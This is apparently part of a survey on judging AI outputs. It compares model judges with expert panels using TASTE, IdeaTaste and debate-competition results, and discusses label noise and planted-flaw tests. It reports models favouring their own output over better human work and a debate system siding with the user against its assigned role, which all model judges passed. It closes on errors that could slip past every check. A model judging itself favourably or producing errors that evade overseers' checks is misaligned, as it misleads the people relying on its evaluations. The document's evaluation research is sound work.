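A method with lower average accuracy than the model can still be useful if it catches some of the model's errors. Suppose another method is right on 85% of the cases that the model gets right and on 40% of those it gets wrong. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 74%, again slightly below the model's. But it catches 40% of the model's errors, while simply trusting the model catches none. For advice about medicines, that could justify a larger number of false alarms. The comparison should therefore include separate results for the model's right and wrong answers, and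 some estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Can a model supply the overall judgement?

Panels are slow and experts are expensive, so developers would like a model to judge overall quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task where quality is hard to define. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

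The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The lowest-scoring model agreed on about 41%, according to Baig and colleagues. With only 92 pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

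The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, which had no discussion stage like the researchers'. The models also seemed to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. On 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

Other results depend on the kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the expert baseline at designing experiments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) studied more than 90,000 proposals written by models and had experts compare some with human papers without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. An evaluator in a hurry could overrate such proposals, because presentation is visible at once. In Hong's November results, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so using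 a model to judge its own work is also risky.

Using several models as judges does not necessarily help. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) compared six model judges from 2024 and 2025 with the official annotators of a debating competition for AI systems. The judges mostly agreed with one another, especially those made by the same company. On a criterion called Quality, which concerns truth and evidence, only 15% to 18% of the responses that each judge passed also satisfied the annotators, compared with about 24% of all responses.

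In one debate, the system was supposed to argue against the user but argued for the user's side. Its response was clear and factually sound. All six judges passed it on all four criteria, while the annotators failed it on all four.

For now, a developer can use a model to screen answers and suggest faults, but should keep human judgements of whole outputs as the standard. Before relying on a model judge for a task, the developer should compare its judgements with people's on a few hundred cases, and repeat the comparison whenever the judge or the model in training changes.

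### When the experts may be wrong

One objection is that experts make mistakes too, and that nobody has a gold label for the hardest tasks. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, nearly every model did better than the single clinician who served as the expert baseline. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists showed low agreement about models' responses even with a shared rubric. In *TASTE*, researchers' agreement was only 53% before discussion.

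Imperfect labels can still be useful if the developer knows roughly how often they are wrong. Suppose one proposal in each *TASTE* pair is better, and that the label and a second researcher are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each was right about 87% of the time, they would agree 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87% on the test, not 100%, and a model that scored 60% would really be right about 64% of the time. Label errors would lower the model's score slightly, but they would not explain the gap between the model and the researchers. This correction fails if experts share a misconception, because their mistakes are then not independent.

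Experts also become more reliable when they have more time and can help one another. In *TASTE*, discussion and selection for strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%, partly because some disagreements came from misreading a proposal. Several clinicians set the labels for the medical questions on which a single clinician did so badly. But selecting for confidence removes the cases experts find hardest, so a good score on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of performance on those cases.

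Testing an evaluation with planted flaws does not require knowing the ideal answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues needed to know only that each altered answer was worse than its original. A developer can plant an error in a research plan that no expert could fully evaluate and see whether the evaluation detects it. For some tasks, the developer can also check the outcome by running the proposed experiment or seeing whether the code fails in use.

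When no expert can judge a task, none of these tests can establish that a check captures everything important. A developer can try the method on increasingly difficult tasks that experts can still judge and see whether its accuracy declines. Applying it to tasks beyond that range still means extrapolating, and a model that produces errors nobody can recognise could pass every test described here.
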